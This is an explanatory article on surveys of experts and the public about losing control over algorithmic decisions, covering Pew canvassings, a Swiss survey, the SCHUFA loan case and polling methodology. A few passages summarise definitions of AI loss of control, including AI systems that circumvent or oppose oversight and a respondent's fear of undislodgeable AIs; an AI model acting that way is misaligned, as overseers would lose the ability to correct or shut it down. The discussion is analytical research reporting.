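# What the public and experts expect about losing control over algorithmic decisions

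## What surveys mean by control over a decision

A decision about or for a person is algorithmic when software makes or substantially shapes it. The software may refuse someone a loan, pick their route to work or choose which news they see first. Since at least 2017, researchers have asked experts and the public whether people will stay in control of such decisions. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, ran several of the best-known surveys, and academic groups ran others.

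People worried about losing control over algorithmic decisions before today's artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots existed. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) described everyday software that ranked search results, filtered email and tried to guess the highest price a shopper would pay. Users could not tell how it did any of this, and Bodo and colleagues thought this opacity produced "a sense of lost control". Feeling a loss of control, actually losing it and expecting to lose it are three different things. Surveys cover the feeling and the expectation, often using the same word for both.

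### One loan refusal, four arrangements

According to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT, a German bank relied on a credit score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency, when it refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. OQ asked SCHUFA to erase data about her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, since the agency had only calculated a number. Who made the decision mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

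The EU's highest court ruled against SCHUFA in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). National Law Review explains that calculating a score counts as automated decision-making if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had described a low score as leading "in almost all cases" to refusal, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, treats that finding of fact as the reason the score was a decision. The definition above includes decisions that software "substantially shapes" because a bank employee may sign a refusal letter when the score has already determined the outcome.

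Surveys that ask how people would like such decisions to work usually offer a range of arrangements. The clearest set comes from a Swiss survey by Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, which included a loan decision based on credit history among its seven scenarios. Respondents chose the "optimal way" to make each decision from four options, which would look roughly like this at a bank:

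| Option in the survey | At the bank |
|---|---|
| AI only | The software refuses the loan and no employee looks at the file. |
| AI decision with human oversight | The software refuses the loan. An employee always checks, and steps in if necessary. |
| AI-assisted human decision | The software recommends refusal. A loan officer decides. |
| Human only | A loan officer decides without any AI involvement. |

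Human oversight generally means that a person can check, correct or overrule an automated decision. Engineers call it "human-on-the-loop" when an employee supervises the system and "human-in-the-loop" when a loan officer makes the decision. If the supervising employee does nothing, the system's refusal stands, whereas an application stays undecided until the loan officer acts. Baumann and colleagues merge these two options into "human-AI collaboration" in some of their results, which is reasonable for some purposes but obscures who decides.

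The OQ case also shows how easily software that advises a human can end up making the decision. Formally, the bank's software only advised a human. If the human follows that advice in almost every case, the result for the applicant is very close to software deciding alone. A respondent who picks "AI-assisted human decision" is presumably imagining a loan officer who weighs the advice, but in practice the officer may not do so.

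Two details of wording affect how to read the Swiss answers. Respondents were asked separately how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make the decision. That question didn't mention a human check, so a person could call AI decisions unacceptable there and still choose AI with oversight without contradiction. Before answering, respondents also read a definition of AI that covered current systems and their obvious further developments but excluded film villains such as Skynet. Their answers therefore concern ordinary software and provide little evidence of their views on superintelligence.

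In all four arrangements, any human involved works for the bank, and the applicant has no say.

### Expected, perceived and desired control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. On this definition, a borrower who wants a car loan has some control if she can find out what lowers her score, correct a mistake in it, or apply to a lender that scores differently. The definition is close to what surveys call human agency, a person's ability to make and act on their own choices.

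Chin and colleagues cite Skinner's distinction in psychology between objective control, which a person actually has, and subjective control, which a person feels they have. Surveys can directly measure only subjective control. A borrower may feel in charge because the bank's app is pleasant to use, or helpless because she has never heard of her right to contest a refusal.

Subjective control covers three separate quantities. Expected control is a respondent's prediction of who will control decisions in the future, as when experts in 2022 forecast how much say people would have in 2035. Perceived control is how much control a respondent feels they have now. Desired control is how much they want, regardless of how much they expect to get.

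The Pew survey *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived and desired control with separate questions. The first asked how much control respondents think they have in *whether* AI is used in their lives, from a great deal to none. The second asked whether they would like more control over *how* AI is used in their lives, were comfortable with the amount they had, or were not sure. The difference between "whether" and "how" is small but real, since a borrower might accept that banks use scoring software and still want a say in what data it uses. The second question also measures desired change from the respondent's current level of control, so someone with a lot of control and someone with hardly any could both answer "comfortable". It has no option for wanting less control.

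A person can expect to lose control over a decision, feel little control over it now and still not want more. For example, a sixty-year-old borrower might expect software to decide nearly every loan within ten years without a human looking, and feel she has no say today in how her bank scores her. Asked whether she wants more control, she might say she is comfortable, because software approved her last loan in minutes, while her branch manager in the 1990s kept her waiting for weeks and asked about her husband's job. Chin and colleagues explain how these answers can be consistent by distinguishing between levels of goals. A person can give up control at a lower level (how the bank assesses the file) while keeping it at a higher one (getting the car). They compare this to a shepherd, who controls the flock without commanding each sheep.

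People can expect to lose control over a decision without fearing it, and they can feel they have little control without wanting regulation. Others might make the same forecast in despair. To tell these groups apart, a survey must also ask how much control people want, and many do not.

### A person's control and humanity's control

In AI policy, and increasingly in polls, "loss of control" can also mean that humans can no longer govern AI systems at all. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, treats this separately from people's control over their own lives. According to IISD's summary, the report lists possible loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks.

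There is no agreed definition of loss of control. The 2026 edition of the safety report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", but doesn't specify whether they could regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews these and other definitions and proposes three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible,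 to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

The loan refusal shows how much the two meanings can differ. If a bank's scoring software does exactly what the bank wants, the bank still has control over it and could quickly switch it off, but the refused applicant may still have no way to contest the score. If the software began refusing everyone from one postcode against the bank's wishes, that would probably count as a deviation, and the bank could quickly stop it.

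Chin and colleagues think that most writing about loss of control is too narrow, because it concerns losing control *of AI* and neglects losing control of the things people care about. An individual, an organised group or humanity can lose control in this second sense without any AI gaining control of anything. One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud after software had flagged them as high-risk. They conclude that the potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time.

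This definition is so wide that it includes a broken thermostat. Stix and colleagues warn that, without a common and clear definition, people may "cry wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, and a definition this wide could cause the same problem. Chin and colleagues' most useful point for reading surveys is that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. If a poll question specifies neither, some respondents will answer about loan refusals and others about extinction, and their answers will be counted together.

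*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because competitors do so or because they trust the results, and the decisions become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is impractical. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight. One bank automating its loan decisions is ordinary business. If other lenders, employers, insurers and welfare offices all automated their decisions too, and nobody could follow those decisions any longer, the many individual losses of control might add up to a collective one. Whether they would remains an open question, which the paper does not settle because it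 assesses evidence only on active loss of control.

### Who answered, and how far the answers carry

Researchers draw a probability sample by chance from a known population, which lets them project the results to that population within a stated margin of error. Kennedy and colleagues' survey used a probability sample from Pew's panel. Pew recruits the panel by mailing invitations to randomly selected home addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. In June 2025, 5,023 panel members answered the survey.

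For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters quote that case. With n = 5,023, the square root comes to 0.00705, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0138, or about 1.4 percentage points. If Pew could repeat the draw many times, about 95 in 100 samples would land within that distance of the true share.

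Pew publishes a margin of error of 1.6 points, which is larger than the formula for a simple random sample gives, mainly because of weighting. Some groups answer less often than others, and Pew deliberately over-recruited Asian adults in this survey. It therefore counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less, so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party, frequency of internet use and other traits. This corrects the mix but makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people. A simple random sample of about 3,750 people would have the same margin of error.

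The margin of error is wider for smaller groups, such as 4.2 points for the 761 respondents under 30. If we treat two surveys of this size and design as independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points, so a one-point rise from one year to the next could easily be noise.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. Just 11% of those approached answered Pew's recruitment surveys, and after refusals and dropouts the cumulative response rate is 3%. Weighting corrects for this on traits that Pew can check against outside figures such as the census. If people who join panels differ from people who ignore the invitation in some other way, such as their trust in institutions, weighting cannot correct for it unless that difference is correlated with one of those traits. Pew also warns that question wording and practical difficulties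 can add error.

For the Swiss survey, a survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers. Baumann and colleagues report 95% intervals, but with a quota sample, such intervals depend on the assumption that the people who answered resemble the rest of their group.

A canvassing collects opinions from invited or self-selected people, typically experts. It has no margin of error, because calculating one requires every member of the population to have a known chance of selection. Nobody has a complete list of technology experts, and those who are invited choose whether to reply, so a margin calculated from the number of replies would be meaningless. Suppose half of all experts expect people to lose control, and these pessimists are twice as likely to reply as the others. On average, two thirds of the replies will be pessimistic, and collecting ten thousand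 replies would only bring the result closer to that wrong figure. Weighting cannot correct this, because there is no census of experts to weight the replies against.

A canvassing can gather people's reasons with open-ended questions. Respondents answer in their own words, and researchers then sort, or "code", the answers into categories. Polls of the public also use such questions. Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated the risks of AI to society as high or low for their main reason. One answer could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares also apply only to the people who were asked the question. If half of adults rate the risks as high and a fifth of that half mention control, then a tenth of all adults have mentioned it. Others may well agree but not have thought to write it down.

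A survey category about control can cover different concerns. Pew has one for concerns about people's ability to control AI, and illustrates it with a reply from a man in his sixties who thinks society will be too slow to regulate the technology. His complaint is at least as much about legislators as about AI itself.

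## Experts and the US public on algorithms, 2017 and 2018

Pew ran three studies relevant to control over algorithmic decisions when most people encountered algorithms through search results, news feeds and credit scores. In two of them, Pew canvassed experts, who wrote at length about people losing control of their own lives. In the third, Pew surveyed American adults about particular decisions, such as parole and hiring, and respondents hardly mentioned control. Some of that difference probably comes from the different questions the two groups were asked.

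### Experts weigh benefits against harms

In July and August 2016, Pew Research Center and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center invited nearly 8,000 experts and interested members of the public to an online canvassing. They published the answers in February 2017 as *Code-Dependent*. The invitees, who included internet engineers, academics, officials and campaigners, could pass the link on to others. Respondents first read a preamble stating that algorithms would gain influence over the next decade. It described a hope that algorithms would help people do things quickly and fairly, and a fear that they would create discrimination and "enable social engineering". Respondents then said whether the net effect of algorithms on individuals and society would be positive or negative.

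Of the 1,302 people who answered, 38% said the positives would outweigh the negatives, 37% said the reverse, and 25% chose "about 50-50". The gap between optimists and pessimists is roughly a dozen people. Even a wide gap would reveal little about experts in general, since this was a canvassing. (On its page of anonymous answers, Elon University swaps the 37% and the 25%. Pew's report and Elon's own press release both have the figures given here.)

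Respondents agreed much more about whether algorithms would spread. Pew Research Center found that a large majority expected them to keep spreading, mostly out of sight, including many who expected harm. David Clark, an internet pioneer at MIT, thought the good would outweigh the bad. He also predicted that people would put up with outcomes they feared because they felt they had to use the internet to be part of society.

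The researchers sorted 728 respondents' explanations of their answers into seven themes, which are listed in Elon University's *Code-Dependent* press release. None of the themes has the word "control" in its title. Worries about control appear mostly under a theme on the loss of "humanity and human judgment". Other themes cover bias, social divides and unemployment. The researchers used phrases like "many" and "a number of" to describe how common each worry was, so readers can't tell from the themes what share of experts worried about control.

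The respondents Pew Research Center quotes had different worries. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called machines "black boxes" that even their developers did not fully understand. Others were more concerned with what software does to people's choices. Joseph Turow, a communications professor, described algorithms that profile and score people, then use the score to decide which options to show them next. Mary Pratt, a journalist, thought this could take decisions away from people without their noticing. David Golumbia, a professor of digital studies, argued that algorithms leave people unable to know about and manage their own lives, and gave credit scoring as a decades-old example. An anonymous respondent thought the main practical difference when a bank's software refuses a loan is that the applicant can't appeal.

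Bart Knijnenburg, a computer scientist who studies recommender systems, feared instead that following an algorithm's advice would be "simply too convenient". Unlike the refused borrower, who wants to change the outcome and can't, Knijnenburg's user could choose another film at any time but doesn't bother. Chin and colleagues define control as an ability, so by their definition that user may not have lost any. Knijnenburg would presumably reply that people who always take the suggestion eventually stop forming their own preferences.

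Optimists answered some of these concerns. Jonathan Grudin, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that algorithms "are not in control; people create and adjust them". That is true, but the people who adjust a credit score are rarely the people it describes. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, expected algorithms to do more good than harm because people already judge each other by crude stereotypes, which richer data could replace. His argument about accuracy is a good reply to someone worried about bias, but a weaker reply to Golumbia, because an applicant may have no more say over an accurate score than over a crude one.

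### A hopeful majority and its main worry

Pew and Elon returned to the subject in the summer of 2018, this time asking about AI. Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018) collected answers from 979 people for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*. Kelleher (2018) called them "AI experts" in a *Fortune* news story, *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, but that label is too narrow. Among the 519 who described their background, a third were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists, 13% futurists or consultants and 8% technology developers or administrators. Some of the academics no doubt worked on AI, but the invitations also went to lawyers, political scientists and civil society groups.

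Respondents were asked which of two outcomes was more likely by 2030. In one, AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them", leaving most people better off most of the time. In the other, it would "lessen human autonomy and agency to such an extent" that most people would be no better off. Sixty-three percent chose the hopeful outcome and 37% chose the other. These shares add up to 100%, so they evidently exclude the 25 people who chose neither.

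Anderson and colleagues then listed the five concerns that came up most often in the written answers. Individuals' loss of control over their lives came first, followed by the use of data for profit or power, job losses, the decay of people's skills as they depend on machines, and "mayhem" from autonomous weapons, cybercrime and propaganda. On loss of control, Anderson and colleagues described people ceding decisions to "black box" tools without any input and without learning how the tools work. They said this was already happening and would get worse. The list has no counts, so it does not show how much more often loss of control came up than job losses.

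Most respondents could be hopeful and still worry about control because the pessimistic option applied only if people lost so much autonomy that it cancelled out every benefit. A respondent who expected people to lose some control and gain much better medicine counted as an optimist. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, was confident that both outcomes in the question would happen, but said that whether people would be better off was a separate matter. He thought people would be "functionally rich and decisionally poor" if nobody oversaw the industry.

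Pew also asked all respondents for their "hope or fear", which invited optimists to describe their worries. Greg Shannon, a computer security scientist at Carnegie Mellon, expected better outcomes to outnumber worse ones by four to one at first and two to one in the long run. But he also thought some people would cede their agency to AI in games, work and community life, which he compared to opioid addiction.

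The most important explanation is probably that many respondents saw the gain and the loss as parts of the same trade. They thought people hand over decisions because software is convenient and good at finding patterns, or because they need it to compete at work and take part in social life. Kostas Alexandridis, who writes about multi-agent systems, expected independence to be "sacrificed and replaced by convenience". If so, people will delegate more as software improves, and someone who forecasts large benefits should also forecast less control.

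The question's wording may also have raised the ranking of lost control. Before answering, respondents had read about "autonomy and agency" and about people becoming "even more dependent" on AI, and these phrases closely match two of the five leading concerns, lost control and dependence. The prompt did not create the worry about control, because the 2016 respondents had raised lost autonomy without seeing either phrase. But the wording does make the first-place ranking in 2018 weaker evidence that lost control was respondents' main concern.

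For similar reasons, the 37% does not measure how many respondents expected people to lose control. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation expected most people to be worse off because AI would concentrate wealth and power in a few monopolies, but the only pessimistic option was about autonomy. The 63% could also include people who expected some loss of control but thought it was worth accepting.

Baratunde Thurston, a writer and futurist, was unusual in distinguishing the control he expected from the control he wanted. He described a world where algorithms choose people's breakfast, workout and route to work, and wrote that "this is not the future I want, but it is what I expect". He blamed the pursuit of profit, and imagined a mapping app that offered the most beautiful commute instead of the fastest. A driver who took that route would still be following software, so Thurston's complaint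 was mainly about whose goals the software serves.

Almost all of this concerned people's control over their own lives. Anderson and colleagues report that only "a few" respondents worried about the destruction of humanity. One respondent, the psychologist Robert Epstein, took the possibility seriously. He thought AIs would probably be sentient by 2030 and that people would have no way of dislodging them.

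The positive share of experts rose from 38% in the 2016 canvassing to 63% in the 2018 one, but removing the "50-50" option from the 2018 question could have produced the whole rise without anyone changing their mind. The pessimistic share was 37% both times. If everyone in the middle group in 2016 had moved to the positive side, the result would have been exactly 63% to 37%. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the questions also differed in other ways and the two groups of respondents were not the same.

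### Four decisions put to the public

After the second canvassing but before its results were published, Pew released *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018), a probability-sample survey of 4,594 US adults. It was conducted in May and June 2018 and had a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. Each respondent read either the finance score or the parole scenario, and then one of two scenarios about hiring. About 2,300 people therefore judged each scenario, so the margin for a single scenario is roughly 2.4 × √2, or 3.4 points.

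| Scenario | What the software does | Unacceptable | Unfair | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance score | Scores people on their online habits and other personal data, to help businesses decide on loans and offers | 68% | 66% | 45% |
| Video interviews | Compares candidates on video with successful employees, to help a firm decide whom to hire | 67% | 66% | 59% |
| Résumé screening | Scores résumés and passes only those above a threshold to a hiring manager | 57% | 57% | 52% |
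| Parole | Compares prisoners with other people convicted of crimes, to help decide on release | 56% | 49% | 51% |

The last two columns combine the answers "not very" and "not at all", so rounding may put them off by a point.

Many people objected to software that they thought would work. Smith found that 54% expected the finance score to be effective at identifying good customers, but only 32% thought it fair to consumers and 31% found it acceptable. Half thought the parole score would be fair to prisoners, but a majority still found it unacceptable. Some of its supporters compared it with the people who make parole decisions now, including a 42-year-old man who thought that "letting people decide is far more flawed". Another 13% of supporters accepted it on the condition that it was only one factor among several, which is close to the "AI-assisted human decision" in the later Swiss survey.

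Views also differed by race and ethnicity. Some 45% of Black and 47% of Hispanic respondents thought the finance score would be fair, compared with 25% of white respondents. Black respondents were the most critical of the parole score, which 61% called unfair, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents. A general distrust of algorithms would not produce this pattern. Smith doesn't establish the reason, but people may well be comparing each program with how banks and parole boards have treated them.

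### Reasons in people's own words

After each scenario, Pew asked people why they found the program acceptable or not. Among those who rejected the finance score, 26% mentioned privacy, and a 63-year-old woman said it was "like spying". Another 20% thought online data gives an incomplete or inaccurate picture of a person, 15% called the score unfair or discriminatory, and 9% saw no connection between the data and creditworthiness.

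Of those who rejected parole scores, 26% said that every person or circumstance is different, and 25% said that people can change or that the software might have outdated information. A 46-year-old woman objected to deciding someone's future "based on another person's choices". Only 12% said that a human needed to be involved.

The most common objection to video interview analysis was that it would not work (20%), and 16% said humans should evaluate humans. The analysis was unfair according to 14%, and 13% said that not everyone interviews well. For résumé screening, 36% of objectors said that it took the human element out of hiring or that computers can't judge character, the largest share for any reason in the survey. The process seemed unfair or likely to miss the best person to 23%, and 16% thought résumés were a poor guide to candidates or easy to game.

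Few respondents mentioned control. The closest category was "No way to correct or influence score", which 5% of those who rejected the finance score mentioned. Since 68% rejected the score, that is about 3% of everyone who read the scenario. Of those who accepted it, 4% said it was fine as long as people could correct or remove information, which adds about one percentage point. In the other three scenarios, the only similar category was whether candidates knew of the video analysis or consented to it. 4% of those who accepted the analysis mentioned this, as did 1% of those who rejected it.

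Objreting to the missing human is in one sense a worry about control, since these people wanted a person to make the decision. But that person would be a hiring manager or a parole official, and the applicant would have no more formal say than before. The applicant might gain someone who can listen to an explanation. The results fit this reading quite well. In three of the scenarios, the score "helps" someone decide. Résumé screening is the exception, because no human sees the résumés that fall below the threshold, and it is also where people mentioned the missing human most. Even so, fewer people found résumé screening unacceptable than found video interviews unacceptable, though a person still made the decision after the interviews, so people evidently cared about more than whether a human was involved.

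Some concern about control may also be hidden in other categories. A 27-year-old woman wrote that the finance score "encroaches on someone's ability to freely engage in activities online" and makes people want to hide what they buy. Her answer would fit under privacy, but it also describes people changing their behaviour because software is monitoring them. An 80-year-old man complained that once someone builds a judgement into a program, it becomes "irrefutable gospel". The experts would have recognised both complaints. Their concern about black-box algorithms was rarer among the answers Smith published, although one 46-year-old man did write about "opaque algorithms".

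The two groups also had different prompts. Before the public gave any reasons, Pew had asked them whether each program would be fair and whether it would be effective, and unsurprisingly many wrote about those two things. The experts in 2018 had just read about autonomy and agency. They were also thinking about a whole way of life over a decade or more, in which software picks the news, the route and the film. A single refusal by an employer is a much smaller event, which people would naturally call "unfair".

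*Data Sheet—Americans See Robots Coming, But for Someone Else's Job* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2017) reported that, in another Pew survey, Americans did fear losing control if they had to ride in autonomous vehicles. Passengers would give up the control they have as drivers, whereas job applicants never had control over the hiring decision.

Smith's questions on social media came closer to the hidden influence that worried the experts. Among social media users, 82% found it unacceptable for a platform to remind some users to vote and not others, and 78% found it unacceptable to show some users more of their friends' happy posts and fewer of their sad ones. James Hinton, a writer in the 2016 canvassing, had cited Facebook's experiment with users' emotions as an example of this kind of influence. Each question described a platform treating "some users, but not others" differently, and Pew did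 not ask whether people objected to the manipulation or to the unequal treatment.

### Acceptability and expectation

In its questions about the four scenarios, Pew did not ask who would control such decisions in the future. Someone who finds parole scores unacceptable may expect every state to use them within ten years, or may expect courts to ban them. In the closest thing to a forecast, a general question on bias, 58% said computer programs will always reflect their designers' biases, while 40% thought unbiased decisions were possible. These views concern how good the decisions will be, and a person could hold either one while expecting software to make nearly all of them.

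The canvassings asked for forecasts, but neither asked about control on its own. In 2022, Pew and Elon asked experts directly how much control people would have over decisions by 2035.

People also picture different things now when they hear "AI." In 2018, Anderson and colleagues gave Siri, Alexa and search engines as examples. Four years later, ChatGPT made generative AI, which produces text and images on request, familiar to the public. Someone asked about AI and autonomy today may think of a chatbot that drafts their emails or advises them on a divorce. If people answer differently now than in 2018, they may be thinking of a different technology, their attitudes may have changed, or both. This is less of a problem for Smith's scenarios because they describe what each program does and never call it AI, although a reader today might still imagine a chatbot reading the résumés.

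## The 2022 expert canvassing on human control in 2035

In the summer of 2022, Pew and Elon University asked experts whether AI-powered machines, bots and other systems would, by 2035, be "designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of decisions. The question covered most "tech-aided" decisions relevant to people's lives. Respondents could only answer Yes or No. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reported that 56% of 540 respondents chose No and 44% chose Yes.

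If all 540 respondents answered this question, about 302 chose No and 238 chose Yes, so 32 people switching from No to Yes would have produced a tie. A respondent could answer No without expecting any loss of control, and these 540 people do not represent experts in general, so the result does not show that most experts expect humans to lose control.

### What a No meant

To answer Yes, a respondent had to think that companies would design their systems to give people control, that people would find this control easy to use, and that both would be true of most tech-aided decisions in a person's life in 2035. Anyone who doubted one of these had reason to answer No. Yes meant that people would easily control more than half of these decisions and No meant half or less, so a respondent who expected 45% gave the same answer as one who expected zero.

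Pew also gave no baseline for 2022. A respondent who put s at 20% in 2022 and expected it to reach 40% by 2035 was forecasting a large gain in control but should still have answered No. J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, told Anderson and Rainie that society would go on delegating important decisions to complex systems "in 2035 as in 2022".

The words "designed to" limit the forecast to what companies build. A borrower like OQ can gain some control through the courts even if nobody designed the scoring software to give her any. People can also ignore control they have. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, pointed out that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. On a strict reading, an unused override counts towards a Yes, but Anderson and Rainie include his comment among those illustrating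 the case for No.

The word "easily" excludes a good deal of real control. An applicant who can overturn a refusal by hiring a lawyer and waiting eight months has some control over the decision, but not easy control. With "most", trivial and important decisions count equally. Software might suggest forty songs and a route to work in one day, and refuse one mortgage in ten years. A person who can easily change everything except the mortgage decision controls most of her tech-aided decisions, but probably not the one that matters to her.

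In its follow-up question, Pew left out the qualifications about design and ease and asked respondents to explain why humans would or would not be in control of "important decision-making" in 2035. The written explanations therefore partly answer a different question from the one that produced the percentages. Elon University's news release, *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report*, also described the forecast as being about "key" and "essential" decisions.

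It is also unclear which humans the respondents had in mind. A loan decision is relevant to the borrower's life, but the bank makes it. Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist whose comment appears on the Yes side, wrote that human agency is "deeply involved in designing the systems". The agency he describes belongs mainly to the designers, and a borrower could have none. Matias thought society would be asking "which humans are in control", but the two answer options did not let respondents specify which humans they meant.

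### One reply with several answers

Stephen Downes, the Canadian education researcher who was among the optimists in 2016, posted his 2022 reply on his blog, Half an Hour. He began with three readings of the question: whether any technology could allow people to be in control, whether some such technology will exist, and whether most technology will be like that. He was sure that the technology would exist but much less sure that people would use it, so his answer is Yes on the first two readings and probably No on the third.

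His answer also varied with the decision. He imagined a thermostat that sets the temperature based on the weather, the cost of energy and the owner's health and finances. He expected people to be able to override it, although residents of an apartment block might face restrictions. If an automated system denied someone credit, however, he saw no reason to think a human could, or even should, override the decision.

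Downes thought most decisions would resemble the thermostat, so a simple count of decisions would favor Yes. But he also expected vendors to use AI to choose which products and prices a shopper sees, leaving the shopper to make the final choice from options selected to benefit the vendor. By the end of the post, he thought the decisions that need or allow human input "might be vanishingly few", depending on the state of individual rights. He doesn't say which option he picked, and either one would have left out most of what he wrote.

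The two options forced other people with mixed forecasts to pick a side. In 2016, when Pew and Elon offered "about 50-50" on a different question, a quarter of respondents chose it. In 2022, Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation, design and management in Denmark, wrote that the future would "clearly cut both ways". One of the main themes Anderson and Rainie found among the Yes answers was that technology will bring both more and less agency, depending on who owns it and what it is for. This middle position counted as a Yes. If Pew had offered a middle option and 33 of the roughly 302 No respondents had taken it, there would have been no majority for No.

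### Hopes mixed with forecasts

On its methods page, Pew Research Center describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that systems will allow easy control, but the answer option said only that systems "WILL" be like this. "Hope or expect" may just be loose wording. If some respondents did pick Yes out of hope, fewer than 44% expected easy control. Pew didn't ask about hopes separately, so we don't know how many did this.

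Pew measured expected control but not desired control, and a No could also express a hope. Elon University quotes Marcus Foth, an Australian professor of informatics, as saying that, given the problems facing humanity and the planet, it would be "absolutely a good thing" if the humans now in control were no longer in control of decision-making in 2035. Jones told Anderson and Rainie that "the question you didn't ask" was whether automation of this kind is good for humans.

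Respondents also read an introduction before they answered. It stated as fact that people "are outsourcing some decision-making and autonomy to digital tools", and added that some worry about humans handing over even life-and-death decisions, while others expect designs to include more human input. It is hard to know how much this affected the answers, since everyone read the same text.

### Who answered in 2022

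Pew and Elon emailed more than 10,000 invitations to experts and interested members of the public. Many of the names came from earlier canvassings, and others from a 2003 study of people who had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. Pew and Elon received fewer than one reply for every 18 invitations. They had encouraged invitees to forward the link, so some of those replies may have come from people who were not on the list.

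The questionnaire was open from June 29 to August 8, 2022, according to Pew Research Center, or from June 28 to August 22, according to Elon University. Either way, respondents answered before ChatGPT was released that November. Elon University thought the timing mattered less than it might seem, because many respondents assumed that similar systems would be part of daily life within a decade. Anderson and Rainie included a ChatGPT-generated answer in favor of Yes in the report, which came out in February 2023.

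Of the 540 respondents, 342 explained their answer in writing. Among those who gave personal details, 73% were in North America and 75% were men. Asked for their main area of interest, 37% called themselves professors or teachers, 15% futurists or consultants, 15% research scientists and 9% advocates or activists. Only 7%, or about 24 people, were technology developers or administrators, although the question was about how developers would design their systems. The 56% therefore mostly reflects what outsiders expect rather than the industry's account of its own plans, though outsiders may well be better judges of what companies have an incentive to build.

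Pew warns that the results are "not projectable" to anyone other than the people who answered, and a small difference in willingness to reply would be enough to produce them. Suppose Pew had invited 5,000 experts who would answer No and 5,000 who would answer Yes. If 6.0% of the first group and 4.8% of the second replied, the result would be 56% No to 44% Yes, even though the invited experts were evenly split. People who worry about human agency are probably more willing to write about it without pay, but some of the most worried may have stopped answering such invitations years ago. The replies can't show which effect was larger.

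### Individual agency in "Being Human in 2035"

Pew and Elon published one more joint canvassing in June 2023, about the best and worst changes in digital life by 2035. Elon's Imagining the Internet center changed its name to the Imagining the Digital Future Center and continued without Pew. According to its *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026), the center canvassed more than 300 experts in the autumn of 2023 and polled the US public at the same time to ask about AI's effects by 2040 on personal life, elections, health care, education and other areas.

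The next canvassing had a separate item on agency. It ran from December 27, 2024 to February 1, 2025, according to Benton Institute's *Being Human in 2035*. Respondents judged how the "coming Humanity-Plus-AI future" would affect 12 human traits by 2035, compared with when people were not using advanced AI tools. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Graphic* (2025) gives the answers of 301 experts. On "individual agency and the ability to act independently", 44% expected more negative than positive change, 29% more positive than negative, 16% a fairly equal amount of each, and 8% little or no change.

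Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025) lists agency among nine traits for which the experts predicted mostly negative change. That overstates the result, because only 44% predicted this for agency. At least half of the experts were pessimistic about only two of the nine traits, and agency had the largest share of optimists.

The same experts were more hopeful about people's decision-making and problem-solving, where 40% expected mostly positive change and 30% expected mostly negative change. These answers are consistent if AI helps people choose well but makes them less able to manage without it. A borrower with an AI adviser might find a cheaper loan than she could alone, but not know how to compare loans when the adviser is unavailable. An expert considering this case could give a negative answer about agency because the borrower depends on the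 adviser, even if she can easily overrule it, which is what Pew asked about in 2022.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center writes that the 2025 views "echo" its reports on the 2018 and 2022 canvassings, which is a fair description of the essays. Lior Zalmanson, a professor at Tel Aviv University, described an "illusion of mastery" in which people feel they command their digital assistants while ceding control to the companies behind them. Several respondents in 2022 had made similar points.

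The percentages from 2022 and 2025 aren't directly comparable, because respondents forecast a level of control in 2022 and a direction of change in 2025. Someone who expected people to have easy control over 60% of their tech-aided decisions in 2035, down from 90% before advanced AI, would answer Yes to the 2022 question and expect negative change in 2025. By coincidence, 44% was the share of optimists in 2022 and the share of pessimists in 2025. Without the middle answers, the 2025 respondents split 60% to 40% towards the negative, which is close to the 2022 split of 56% to 44% but measures something different.

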